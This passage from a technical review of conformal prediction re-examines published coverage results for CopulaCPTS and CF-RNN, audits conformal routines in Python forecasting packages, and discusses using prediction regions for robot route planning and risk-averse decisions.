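Sun and Yu repeated each experiment three times to allow for randomness in training the network. For COVID-19 they had 100 calibration series and 80 test series, and they report that one of the three trials was invalid. Retraining a network doesn't produce new test series, so if the three runs used the same 80 regions, the standard error from the test set alone stays at 3.4 percentage points. Sun and Yu also warn that performance deteriorates when either half of the calibration data is too small.

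### The retest

Pang and Margellos used Sun and Yu's code to train one forecasting network per task, which they kept fixed. They then split the remaining series at random into calibration and test sets 50 times, and for each split they built regions at ten levels from 50% to 95%. Sun and Yu's runs instead varied the network and kept the data fixed.

On the particle and drone tasks, CopulaCPTS covered between 89.8% and 91.5% at the 90% level, close to Sun and Yu's results. The COVID-19 results were very different. The lengths below are totals over the 50 days.

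| Method | 85% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | 86.2%, length 106 | 91.4%, length 133 | 96.4%, length 186 |
| Weights fitted by Cleaveland and colleagues | 86.4%, length 125 | 91.4%, length 161 | 96.0%, length 220 |
| CopulaCPTS | 73.2%, length 93 | 77.1%, length 105 | 81.4%, length 117 |
| CF-RNN | 92.8%, length 165 | 92.8%, length 165 | 92.8%, length 165 |
| Dropout | 12.8%, length 7 | 15.6%, length 9 | 19.3%, length 10 |

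At the 90% level, CopulaCPTS's regions are 21% shorter than OSCP's, but they miss 23% of the paths. A reader who looked only at length would choose dropout, or CopulaCPTS if dropout's regions seemed implausibly short.

CopulaCPTS is also less efficient here when the methods are compared by achieved coverage. With a 95% target, it covered 81.4% of the paths with a length of 117, while OSCP with an 85% target covered 86.2% with a length of 106.

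#### Why CF-RNN has one size for three levels

CF-RNN gives each of the 50 days a miscoverage level of α/50. With 160 calibration series, the rank of the error that sets the interval is

⌈161 × (1 − α/50)⌉.

For α = 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the expression inside the brackets is 160.5, 160.7 and 160.8, so the rank is 161 each time, but there are only 160 errors. The correct interval is therefore infinite. The code evidently uses the largest error instead, which is the same at every level.

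CF-RNN divides α by 50 on this task, so the rank exists only if α is at least 50/161, or about 0.31. Of the ten coverage levels in the experiment, the six from 70% upwards therefore share one region. Pang and Margellos state the general condition in a footnote, but CF-RNN does not meet it at those six levels.

The substitute region has a much weaker guarantee. A new error exceeds the largest of 160 with probability at most 1/161, so over 50 days Boole's inequality gives whole-path coverage of at least 1 − 50/161, or 69%. The actual coverage, 92.8%, is higher because misses on different days tend to occur on the same paths. It is the same whichever level the user chooses, so it is above the 85% and 90% targets and below the 95% one.

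For this task, CF-RNN needs at least 499 calibration series to produce a valid finite 90% uncertainty region. Sun and Yu count only 380 UK regions, so with one series per region, there are too few even if all of them are used for calibration.

CF-RNN's regions aren't as oversized as their reputation suggests. Linear interpolation between the results in the table gives a length of about 148 for OSCP at 92.8% coverage, and about 179 for the method of Cleaveland and colleagues. CF-RNN's length of 165 lies between them.

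Two other published results for CF-RNN don't fit the method as described.

- Sun and Yu also had too few calibration series for COVID-19, and using the largest error would give the same region at the 90% and 99% levels. They report 95.4% and 100% coverage, with a printed area about 200 times as large at 99%, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.
- On the drone task, Pang and Margellos report that CF-RNN covered 100.0% of paths at the 85% level, with a standard deviation of zero. With 200 calibration series and ten steps, each step's interval uses the 198th smallest error and so covers 198/201, or 98.5%, on average over the splits. Whole-path coverage can't be higher than that. Either the code built larger regions than the method prescribes or it counted coverage differently.

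#### Why CopulaCPTS fell short

The forecaster is unlikely to explain the difference in coverage, because OSCP and the method of Cleaveland and colleagues used the same forecasts for the same series and covered 91.4%. Unlike CopulaCPTS, they set the final threshold on series they had not used for fitting.

A more likely cause is the flaw described earlier: CopulaCPTS chooses and checks its thresholds on the same series. It fits 50 thresholds to 80 series for COVID-19, but only 10 to 100 for the drone and 25 to 250 for the particles, where coverage was close to 90%. If the errors on the 50 days were independent, setting each day's threshold at the largest of its 80 errors would still cover only (80/81)⁵⁰, or 54%, of new paths. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the method would cover about 90%. The measured coverage of 77% lies between these two values.

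The size of the halves doesn't explain the difference between the papers, because Sun and Yu's were smaller, with 50 series each, and they still report 90.5% coverage. If their three runs shared one split of the data, it may have been a lucky one. Coverage in the retest varied from split to split with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so 90.5% is about two standard deviations above the average of 77.1%.

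The search for thresholds may also have failed. Sun and Yu's code replaces the count of covered series with a smooth approximation, so that it can improve the thresholds in small steps, and adds a penalty that pushes them down. It stops after 500 steps, even if too few series are inside. Settings that worked on one dataset may therefore leave the thresholds too low on another. Counting the series in the second half that lie inside the final thresholds would test this. At the 90% level, there should be at least 73 of the 80. If there are fewer, the search failed. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be fitting and checking on the same series.

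In the retest, Pang and Margellos used 740 series (500 for training, 160 for calibration and 80 for testing) from a country with 380 regions. Some regions probably appear more than once, and series from the same region aren't independent. This could affect every method's coverage, but it can't explain why only CopulaCPTS and dropout fell so far below the target.

### Other retests

English and colleagues tested both methods on COVID-19 cases, forecasting ten days ahead instead of 50. *JAPAN* (2025), which proposes a method based on estimated probability densities, repeated its tests over 25 random splits. The target coverage is 90% in every row.

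| COVID-19 test | CopulaCPTS | CF-RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Yu, 3 runs | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Pang and Margellos, 50 splits | 77.1% | 92.8% |
| English and colleagues, recurrent network | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| English and colleagues, encoder-decoder network | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| *JAPAN*, 25 splits | 85% | 92% |

CopulaCPTS's coverage is below 90% in every retest. The two rows from English and colleagues are weak evidence that the network matters. With 80 test regions, they correspond to 68 and 63 hits, and chance could easily produce that difference.

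*Conformalised Conditional Normalising Flows for Joint Prediction Regions in time series* (English and Lippert, 2024) probably reports the same experiment as English and colleagues, so counting both papers would count it twice. It gives CopulaCPTS coverages of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.78 on the two particle tasks and COVID-19, while English and colleagues report 85.6%, 86.4% and 78.75% with the encoder-decoder network. The dropout figures also match.

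The ranking of the methods can also change. With a recurrent network on the particle tasks, English and colleagues found that CF-RNN had narrower regions and higher coverage than CopulaCPTS. On the noisier task, CF-RNN had an average width of 0.25 and coverage of 95.6%, compared with 0.57 and 90.4% for CopulaCPTS. Pang and Margellos found that CopulaCPTS had smaller regions on both particle tasks. They used 500 calibration series, while Sun and Yu used 2,250, and having fewer series hurts CF-RNN in particular. At the 90% level, CF-RNN's radius at each step is then the second largest error instead of the ninth largest, so one or two unusual series can inflate it. On the quieter task, CF-RNN's area varied from split to split by half of its average.

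Each of these papers proposes a method and reports that it does best. This can happen without dishonesty, because authors know how to run their own method well and choose tasks that suit it and measures that reflect its aims. For example, He and Yang prefer the median size, which is barely affected by the few enormous regions their method produces.

Papers can also claim more than their measurements support. English and Lippert present smaller regions as the advantage of their method, but they report only coverage in their experiments. On COVID-19, their method's coverage was 87%, the same as CF-RNN's. *JAPAN* describes the coverage of all methods on its time series as similar, although coverage ranges from 84% to 93% on COVID-19.

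### A benchmark without a new method

Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared existing methods for single series and proposed no new ones. The data were more than 3,000 series of monthly sales from several countries, in sectors such as fashion, restaurants and electronics. AutoARIMA, a standard statistical forecaster that chooses its own settings, predicted the next 12 months. The target coverage was 90%, and every method ran with its default settings.

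Five methods reached 90%:

- multi-step split conformal prediction, with separate errors for each month ahead;
- ACI;
- AcMCP;
- the forecaster's own intervals, which assume normally distributed errors;
- an adaptation of CF-RNN that pools errors across series.

EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal option built into the forecasting software all covered less than the target, SPCI by the most. SPCI had also covered too little in Wang and Hyndman's test on monthly restaurant spending.

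Sabashvili measured whole-path coverage for the adapted CF-RNN and per-step coverage for the other methods, then compared all of them by interval score. CF-RNN's monthly intervals have a level of 1 − 0.1/12, or 99.2%, so they are wide by design. If errors are normally distributed with a known standard deviation, the higher level alone makes its interval score 29% worse than that of ordinary 90% intervals. Its low rank therefore doesn't count against it for a user who needs whole-path coverage.

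Split conformal prediction, ACI and the forecaster's own intervals had the best interval scores, with no statistically significant difference between them. After Sabashvili added more series, split conformal prediction ranked clearly first, the forecaster's own intervals second and ACI third. The test compares average ranks, so the winner's score could be 1% better or 20% better. With enough series, even a tiny difference becomes significant, and testing again after an unclear result raises the chance of a false positive. The paper presents coverage only as a chart and gives no widths or interval scores, so a reader can't judge the size of the advantage.

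Sabashvili attributes split conformal prediction's result to its separate errors for each month ahead. These can explain why it beat methods that lack them, but ACI used the same errors and still came third. A likelier reason is that monthly records are short. At the 90% level, five years of monthly forecasts should contain only about six misses, so ACI has little feedback to adjust from, and each miss may move a level that was already about right. Many online methods do well on half-hourly or hourly data, where a year contains thousands of forecasts. The benchmark supports split conformal prediction as a first choice for monthly sales, but not for every series. On the Australian electricity prices, AcMCP scored better than split conformal prediction in four of five regions.

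### What a comparison should report

1. The target: per-step or whole-path coverage, the horizon, and the same target for every method in a ranking.
2. The forecaster behind each method. If methods need different forecasters, their point errors should appear next to the region sizes.
3. The number of calibration cases, and whether each method's rank exists at every level. Where it doesn't, the table should say "infinite" or "not applicable".
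4. The number of test cases, the number of repeats, and what changes between repeats: the network, the data split or both. A figure after "±" needs a label, because a standard deviation over 50 splits is about seven times the standard error.
5. Coverage in numbers at several levels. A column that doesn't change with the level is an easy sign of trouble.
6. Size in numbers for every method, including invalid ones, with the formula and the units.
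7. Size at equal achieved coverage, without a strict cut-off that removes a method for missing the target by a fraction of a point.
8. The settings of each method, and whether the authors tuned the rivals as carefully as their own.
9. At least one simple method, such as split conformal prediction at each step or the scaled largest error for a whole path.
10. The code and the exact data splits. Several of the puzzles above would take a few minutes to solve with them.

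## Testing the software on data where the answer is known

A bakery chain will probably install a package instead of writing its own conformal code, and the package may contain errors. Sales data alone can't show whether it does, because if the package's 90% intervals cover only 80% of a year's sales, the cause could be a new competitor or a bug. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the rank argument holds exactly, so a shortfall in coverage too large to be chance must come from the software.

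1. Simulate several thousand separate series of independent random numbers.
2. For each series, ask the package for a 90% interval for the next value, using a small number n of past errors, such as 10.
3. Count the share of series whose next value falls inside the interval.
4. Compare this share with r/(n+1), where r is the rank the rule requires. For n = 10 it is 10/11, or 90.9%.

Mistakes are easier to detect with a small calibration set. Using a rank that is one too low reduces coverage by 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration errors. The reduction is 9.1 percentage points when n is 10 and 0.1 points when n is 999. It equals two standard errors with about 45 series in the first case and about 360,000 in the second.

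We can also check the rank without random data by using the numbers 1 to n as the errors, so that the value the package returns is its own rank. *A level is not a rank* (Lalakiya, 2026) does this for ten Python packages. With 20 errors, a 90% interval needs rank 19, but StatsForecast, a popular forecasting package, returns an upper limit of 18.05.

It's important to test several values of n, including some that aren't round. Version 0.46.1 of Darts, another forecasting package, used the rank ⌈0.9(n−1)⌉ + 1 instead of the correct ⌈0.9(n+1)⌉. The two agree whenever n is a multiple of ten, so a test with 10, 50 or 100 errors would not reveal the mistake. On 250 real monthly series, Lalakiya compared the package's coverage with that of the correct rank on the same errors. The difference was zero with 10, 30 or 50 errors, and between 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points with 15, 35 or 55.

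### Intervals from two past errors

In *pyconformal*, the largest audit so far, Manokhin (2026) tested thirteen Python and R packages in November 2026 and went through the code of five of them module by module. Manokhin found about thirty faults, fifteen of which break a guarantee without any error message or warning.

StatsForecast and MLForecast, both from the company Nixtla, have the most serious fault for forecasters. By default, they compute a 90% interval from only two past errors at each step. On 4,000 simulated series, these intervals covered 63% to 65% of outcomes.

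With too few calibration errors, no choice of rank among them can give 90% coverage. An interval as wide as the largest of n errors covers a new outcome with probability n/(n+1), so two errors can cover at most 67% and three at most 75%. A 90% interval needs at least nine errors, and with fewer, a correct program returns an infinite interval or no interval. Darts 0.48.1 uses the largest error instead, and with three calibration errors it covered 75%, the maximum possible. Its default calibration length avoids this problem.

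StatsForecast and MLForecast stay below the ceiling because they take an ordinary quantile of the errors. The usual formula places the 90% quantile at position 1 + 0.9(n−1) among the sorted errors, interpolating between neighbours. Dividing this by n + 1 gives a coverage of about

0.9 − 0.8/(n+1),

which is always below 90%. The formula is exact for uniformly distributed errors and a good approximation for others.

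| Past errors | Ceiling, n/(n+1) | Formula for the ordinary quantile | Measured, both packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (default) | 66.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% to 64.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 77.3% to 78.1% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 82.7% | 82.3% to 83.2% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 86.2% | 86.0% to 86.5% |

In its tutorial, Nixtla promises "theoretical coverage guarantees" and recommends at least two calibration windows "for reliable calibration". In a support reply to an MLForecast user, Nixtla wrote that four or five windows are usually enough and that even two will work. Coverage can reach at most 80% with four windows and 83% with five. In another thread, a Nixtla employee called the implementation "more simplistic and not as robust as the actual methods" in the literature.

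Using more windows takes more history, because the windows don't overlap and each is as long as the horizon. On Nixtla's forum, a user with a 56-day horizon said that ten windows would take 560 days of data, which they didn't always have. A user with enough history for 20 windows can ask for a 95% interval. Its position among the 20 sorted scores, 19.05, is just above the rank of 19 needed for 90% coverage, so it covers about 91%.

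### Three real series

Manokhin also measured how much this matters using real data on daily births in the United States, the daily flow of the Saugeen River, and hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. At each of 1,500 successive times, a simple StatsForecast model predicted the next seven days or 24 hours. It repeated the value from one season earlier for births and electricity, and the latest value for the river.

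All the intervals in the table use these point forecasts and target 90% coverage. The first two rows are StatsForecast's own intervals. Manokhin produced the other two using multi-step split conformal prediction and a version of AcMCP that leaves out its prediction of the next error. The split conformal intervals used every error known at the time of the forecast. Widths are medians in the units of each series.

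| Intervals | US births | Saugeen River | Victoria electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatsForecast, 2 windows (default) | 61.1%, width 518 | 66.0%, width 10.7 | 64.7%, width 1,015 |
| StatsForecast, 10 windows | 80.8%, width 890 | 79.2%, width 29.0 | 82.4%, width 1,839 |
| Multi-step split conformal | 91.0%, width 1,234 | 91.3%, width 74.8 | 90.8%, width 2,393 |
| AcMCP, no error prediction | 89.9%, width 2,025 | 89.7%, width 233 | 89.3%, width 5,941 |

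Someone who compared only widths would choose the StatsForecast default for all three series, although it misses more than a third of the outcomes.

Reaching 90% coverage required wider intervals. If errors are normally distributed, an interval with 90% coverage must be 1.8 times as wide as one with 63% coverage (1.645 standard deviations on each side instead of 0.90). The split conformal intervals were 2.4 times as wide as the default ones for births and electricity, and seven times as wide for the river. A river that is usually calm but sometimes floods produces many small forecast errors and a few huge ones, which probably explains much of the difference. The median also understates the average width of the default intervals, which are mostly narrow but occasionally very wide after one large error.

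Split conformal prediction and AcMCP both reached about 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction covered slightly more on every series, with intervals 39% to 68% narrower than AcMCP's.

StatsForecast applies the same idea as Manokhin's version, but with 2 or 10 errors instead of hundreds, so the results don't show that its method is worse. The point forecasts don't explain the difference in coverage either. When a more elaborate model, AutoETS, forecast the river, coverage was 63.4% with the default, 79.5% with ten windows and 90.0% with split conformal prediction. These are observed frequencies on three series and carry no guarantee. With only the latest 200 errors, split conformal prediction covered 88.4% to 89.6%.

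Lalakiya found similar coverage for the StatsForecast default on real monthly series, 58.4% in one archive and 61.2% in another. With the errors resampled at random to make them exchangeable, coverage was 64.8%, so most of the shortfall comes from the software rather than the data.

### Faults that independent data can't show

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) guarantees a long-run miss rate close to the target for any sequence, so we can test it on a simulated series that drifts.

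MAPIE and TorchCP, two general conformal packages, restrict the working level to a fixed range. Manokhin found that MAPIE missed 10.1% of outcomes on independent data, almost the same as the 10.0% missed by an unrestricted version. On three drifting series, MAPIE missed 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4%, all above the theorem's bound of 10.6%. The unrestricted version missed 10.1% on these series. TorchCP missed 14.0% on a series whose errors followed a random walk, where the bound was also 10.6%.

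An ACI program that stops the level at zero can miss far more often than its target. Suppose ACI has 250 stored errors, a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, and every new error is larger than all the stored ones, so every finite interval misses. After a miss at a level of 0.005, the level should fall by 0.045 to −0.04. The next nine intervals are then infinite and contain their outcomes, which brings the level back to 0.005, so one interval in ten misses. If the program stops the level at zero, a single infinite interval brings it back to 0.005 and the next interval misses, so half of the intervals miss.

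TorchCP never sets the level below 1/(n+1), where the interval extends to the largest stored error. It therefore never returns an infinite interval, and its intervals would miss the true value every day on the artificial series whose errors grow daily.

Multi-step forecasts also need a check that the interval for each horizon uses errors from that horizon. On a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus an independent shock, the best forecast for any horizon is the latest value. The error h steps ahead is the sum of h shocks, so its variance should be h times the variance of one shock. Lalakiya ran this test on sktime, a Python toolkit for time series. The errors sktime used for one-step intervals had a variance of 1.9 instead of 1, because the code used two-step errors.

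This fault makes the intervals too wide, so a check that only looks for low coverage would miss it. It also hid a second fault, the package's use of an uncorrected quantile. At a horizon of one step, the shipped intervals covered 96.7% of outcomes, but with correctly aligned errors they covered 88.7%, so correcting only the alignment would have made coverage worse.

### A better score with too little coverage

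The package conformal-tights predicts several quantiles and then adjusts them on held-out data. PyPI's *Conformal Tights* page advertises "intervals with reliable coverage". Manokhin found that the adjustment doesn't run with fewer than 1,414 training rows. With 300 rows, the package's 90% intervals covered 80.6% of outcomes on average over eight public data sets, none of them time series. With 1,000 rows, they covered 84.2% on seven data sets.

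The adjustment runs with 5,000 rows, but average coverage over five data sets was still only 87.2%. For each case, the package builds two intervals and returns the narrower one. Each kind covers enough by itself (90.6% and 91.3%), but an outcome that only the wider interval contains becomes a miss. The project's own test wouldn't detect this reliably, because it accepts any coverage of at least 97% of the requested level, which is 87.3% for a 90% interval.

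Yet with 5,000 rows, these intervals had a better interval score than split conformal prediction and conformalised quantile regression on four of the five data sets. This can happen if most of the extra misses fall just outside the limits. This package may be a reasonable choice for a user who wants the best score, but not for one who needs 90% coverage.

### Correct results, fixes and the auditor's own package

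Most of the basic routines passed. Manokhin ran MAPIE's standard regression and classification methods in 84 configurations. They met their target in 78 and did not run in the other six because the calibration set was too small. The main methods in the crepes package met their target level in all 114 coverage settings. PUNCC and TorchCP used the exact rank for split conformal prediction at all 9,835 calibration sizes tested. Lalakiya also found that seven implementations from five packages, all for data without a time order, always reached the required rank. Most of the faults were in optional features, newer modules and time-series methods.

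Manokhin wrote pyconformal, which competes with the audited packages, and published the audit in the paper that introduces it. This is a reason to check the findings, and the paper's repository has short scripts that reproduce the faults using only the package concerned. The paper also reports weak results for pyconformal. On strongly autocorrelated errors, pyconformal's version of SPCI covered 85% of outcomes at a 90% target.

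Maintainers have corrected some of the faults. Manokhin found 18 in the module-by-module audits of MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC and TorchCP, and 14 of them weren't on the projects' issue trackers. A user had already reported the StatsForecast problem, but the default stayed at two windows.

Lalakiya filed 16 reports and proposed fixes covering 19 items. By 16 November 2026, maintainers had merged six of the items, and nine were still open. Another contributor fixed the rank in Darts, and that fix shipped in version 0.48.0. Maintainers had merged a matching fix for StatsForecast but not yet released it. They closed the matching fix for NeuralForecast, Nixtla's neural network package, without merging it because they are moving conformal intervals into a separate package. Outside both audits, release notes on R-universe, a site for R packages, describe a correction to an R package that had returned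 finite 90% intervals from fewer than nine observations.

Two windows are too few even with the corrected rank. The results of both audits apply only to the software versions tested, so it's worth repeating the simulation after each upgrade, with the same number of calibration errors as in real use.

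## Using the regions in a decision

A baker with reliable 90% intervals still has to decide how much flour to order. In robot planning, it is easy to see how a region affects a decision, because the region is a patch of ground where someone will probably be standing.

### Regions as areas to avoid

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues plan routes for a robot or car among pedestrians in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023). A neural network forecasts each pedestrian's position at every future step, and recorded walks form the calibration set. The score at each step is the largest error among the pedestrians, so the same radius applies to all of them.

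1. Give each of the k steps a miscoverage level of α/k, as CF-RNN does, and compute the radius rₕ for step h.
2. Draw a circle of radius rₕ around each forecast position at step h.
3. Find the cheapest route that stays at least s + rₕ away from every forecast position at step h, where s is the smallest safe distance, such as half a metre.

The distance from the car to a pedestrian's actual position is at least the distance to the forecast position minus the forecast error. If the pedestrian is inside the circle, the error is at most rₕ, and hence

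distance to the pedestrian ≥ (s + rₕ) − rₕ = s.

With whole-path coverage of at least 1 − α for all pedestrians jointly, the chance of coming too close to any of them during the k steps is at most α.

Planning the whole route at the start is inefficient because the circles for later steps are large. Lindemann and colleagues also test a planner that replans at every step with fresh forecasts and drives only the first step of each plan. The bound on collisions then depends only on the k successive one-step regions, but it holds only if an allowed route exists every time the car plans.

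In the first test, three simulated pedestrians walked for 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. With 2,000 calibration paths and a 95% target, the regions contained 498 of 500 test paths, or 99.6%. Coverage above the target is typical of the Bonferroni correction when errors at neighbouring steps are correlated. The planning objective, which rises with the square of the speed (lower is better), averaged 414 for the single plan and 367 with replanning, 11% less under the same 95% guarantee.

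The second test put a car at a simulated intersection with four pedestrians for 30 seconds, or 60 steps. Planning only once was impossible because no route avoided all the circles. With replanning, the car broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theorem, which allows five in 100. It is a good result, but only an observed frequency, because the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. They had few calibration paths, so they divided α by 30 instead of 60, and Boole's inequality over 60 steps then allows 10% instead of 5%. For each number of steps ahead, they also used the smallest radius found at any time, and they let the planner relax the constraint when no route satisfied it.

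### Choosing the level from the costs

Suppose a vehicle gains 1 by passing a pedestrian, loses 50 in a collision and gains nothing by waiting. If the collision probability is p, passing gives on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p.

Passing is worthwhile on average only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%. We assume for now that the region covers equally often whether or not the vehicle passes. A 90% region that leaves the road clear then guarantees only that p is at most 10%, and at 10% the average loss per pass is 4.1. A 95% region still allows an average loss of 1.55. To rule out an average loss, α must be at most 1/51, and a finite region at α = 1/51 requires n ≥ 1/α − 1 = 50 calibration paths.

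For a gain g and a loss L, the same steps give α ≤ g/(g + L) and n ≥ L/g, so the smallest usable number of calibration paths is the ratio of the loss to the gain. Someone who considers a collision a million times as bad as a short wait would need a million recorded paths, so conformal prediction alone can hardly justify passing. Dividing α among 20 steps raises the minimum in the example from 50 paths to 1,019, so a single score for the whole path needs far fewer calibration paths here.

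Fifty paths are enough only on average over calibration sets. The largest of the 50 scores sets the radius, and the true miss rate is above 1/51 in 37% of calibration sets. A company that calibrates once and then drives for years would want more data. If it still uses the largest score, it needs 152 paths to be 95% sure that its miss rate is below 1/51.

If the company tests regions only at the 90% level, it can't know whether it can rely on them at 98%. The vendor's software described earlier assumes normally distributed errors when the real ones follow a Laplace distribution. Its coverage is right at 90%, but its 98% regions miss 3.7% of the time instead of 2%. If every miss were a collision, each pass would lose 0.9 on average.

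### Regions that are too small or too large

The bound is too pessimistic because it counts every miss as a collision. In a simple model where only some misses are collisions, the forecast gap between the vehicle and the pedestrian is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 metres. The forecast error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, whatever the gap. The vehicle passes whenever the gap is wider than the region's half-width, and it collides if the pedestrian is closer than forecast by more than the gap.

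| Actual coverage | Half-width | Occasions when it passes | Collisions per 1,000 occasions | Average gain per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.00 m | 67% | 28 | −0.74 |
| 90% | 1.64 m | 45% | 7 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 2.33 m | 22% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 99.8% | 3.09 m | never | 0 | 0 |

If the software labels the 68% region as a 98% region, the vehicle passes three times as often as it should and loses money overall. Someone who compared only region sizes or the number of completed trips would prefer this software. The 99.8% region is valid, but a vehicle that uses it never moves. Roboticists call this the robot freezing problem, and the single plan at the simulated intersection failed for the same reason.

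Using the 90% region gives a small average gain because many of the gaps are well beyond its edge. But when the gap is between 1.64 and 2.06 metres, the collision risk is above 1/51, and skipping those passes would raise the average gain from 0.10 to 0.20. The best half-width, 2.06 metres, corresponds to a 96% region. The cost calculation gave 98% because it did not account for the half of the misses that take the pedestrian away from the vehicle.

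### Guarding against the worst point in a region

Robust optimisation applies the same idea to other decisions. For each possible decision, it finds the worst outcome inside the region, and it then chooses the decision whose worst outcome is least bad:

minimise over decisions z the largest cost c(z, u) for any u in the region.

*Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) uses a conformal ellipsoid as the region. In one example, a buyer splits an order between two items whose uncertain costs each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The region is an ellipse that extends two standard deviations. If the buyer splits the order equally, both costs are 1.73 at the worst point in the ellipse, so the worst total is 1.73. A split of 10% and 90% has a worst total of 1.91, so the ellipse gives the buyer a reason to diversify. In a square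 region that runs from -2 to 2 for each cost, the worst point is always the corner where both costs are 2, so every split has a worst total of 2.

Simulations compared decisions based on the conformal ellipsoid with decisions based on an ellipsoid that assumes normally distributed costs, and with decisions that ignore uncertainty. They used two or ten costs, between 100 and 2,500 past observations, and levels from 50% to 95%. The conformal regions had coverage closer to the stated level than the normal regions, but the high quantile of the realised cost, which the buyer wanted to keep low, was no better. In two of the three kinds of data, ignoring uncertainty did better than using either region.

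Part of the explanation may be that the buyer needs to limit only one total, while a 90% ellipse has to bound the total for every possible split at once. With two normally distributed costs, the total for the split the buyer chooses exceeds its bound only 1.6% of the time, and with ten costs about three times in 100,000. The buyer then pays for protection against events far rarer than the 10% risk they specified.

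This can't explain why ignoring uncertainty also performed best when the costs were independent and had the same distribution. Minimising the average cost puts the whole order on one item. For two normal costs, the 95% quantile of the total is then 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for an equal split. Johnstone and Cox say the poor performance needs more study and that they didn't measure the trade-off with average cost.

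### The worst case or the best average

A region gives a list of possible outcomes without saying which are likelier. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that this is enough for one kind of decision-maker. Let u(a, y) be the utility of action a when the outcome is y. The decision-maker wants a rule that picks an action a(x) in situation x and promises a utility ν(x), such that

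P(u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

with the promised utility as high as possible on average. In finance, a utility level that an investment reaches with a chosen probability is called the value at risk.

For the best such rule, we can collect all the outcomes for which the promise holds:

C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)}.

The outcome falls in this set with probability at least 1 − α, so the set is a valid prediction region. Within it, the action a(x) never gives less than ν(x), so a decision-maker who sees only the region and picks the action with the best worst case inside it does at least as well as the rule. Conversely, picking the action with the best worst case in any valid region gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − α. With the right region, this decision-maker therefore does as well as with the full distribution. In the vehicle example, the rule is to pass only if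 no outcome in the region is a collision.

The smallest region is not always the best one for a decision. A region that extends far onto the pavement on the other side of the street doesn't affect the driver, but a few extra centimetres towards the car may make it stop. Kiyani and colleagues build the regions from the utilities and calibrate a single number so that average coverage is at least 1 − α. Their method gives more coverage to situations where this reduces utility only slightly, and less where it reduces utility a lot. Coverage in the difficult situations can then fall below 1 − α, as it does on Saturdays in the bakery's narrowest schedule.

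One experiment compared decision methods on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions: no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility, based on calibrated probabilities, gave the best average utility, but this method chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The risk-averse method at α = 0.02 chose no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

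This comparison depends heavily on the utilities. For a healthy patient, no action is worth 10 and testing 4. For a COVID-19 patient, no action is worth 0 and testing 8. If these are the only two possible conditions, maximising expected utility means taking no action whenever the patient is more than 57% likely to be healthy. If missing a case of COVID-19 were worth −100, the threshold would rise to 95%. A hospital that finds the 60% rate shocking probably has different utilities from those in the table, and using its own would make the expected-utility rule more cautious too.

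#### The case for probabilities

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best use of a prediction set is undefined for someone who wants the best average result. Suppose that person gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees a 95% set that contains B and C. Keeping the old proportions within the set gives 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Dividing the probability equally gives 50% each for B and C. These two readings can lead to different actions, and the set gives no basis for choosing between them. With calibrated probabilities, the rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Kiyani and colleagues agree that calibrated probabilities are the right tool for this goal.

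In the model with the 3-metre gaps, a vehicle that knows the full error distribution gains 0.20 per occasion, compared with 0.17 for one that uses a 98% region. But this advantage depends on the distribution being right. If the forecaster believes the standard deviation is half a metre when it is one metre, the vehicle passes whenever the gap is above 1.03 metres and loses 0.67 per occasion. Hullman and colleagues also note that, with many possible labels, the number of cases needed for calibrated probabilities grows exponentially with the number of labels.

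They add that a probability is calibrated only for the information the model has. If a pedestrian waves the car on, the driver knows something the forecast doesn't include. Prediction regions have this limitation too. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers occasionally present average coverage as if it described an individual case.

### Coverage on the occasions when one acts

The calculation that led to 50 calibration paths assumed that misses are no more common when the vehicle passes than when it waits, which the coverage guarantee does not ensure. Suppose a 98% region leaves the road clear on one occasion in five. If all the misses fall on those occasions, the miss rate when the vehicle passes is 10%. Guaranteeing that the vehicle at least breaks even then requires α to be at most 1/255, which takes at least 254 calibration paths.

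Angelopoulos and colleagues warn about this problem when people use intervals to pick promising cases for follow-up. For example, a bakery chain might forecast how many extra loaves a new oven would sell in each shop, and buy ovens for the tenth of its shops with the highest forecasts. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 10 loaves across shops, and each forecast is the true gain plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The 90% intervals then cover 90% of all shops but only about 71% of the chosen ones, since many of those were chosen because their forecasts were too high.

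*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines selection-conditional coverage, which is the probability that the region contains the outcome given that the user selected the case:

P(outcome in region | case selected) ≥ 1 − α.

If the user fixes the selection rule in advance and it depends only on each case's own inputs, they can apply split conformal prediction using only the past cases that meet the rule. For example, if a vehicle's planning software evaluates passing only when the forecast gap is above 2 metres, the user would calibrate on past cases where the forecast gap was also above 2 metres. If one case in five qualifies, getting 50 calibration paths takes about 250 recorded paths.

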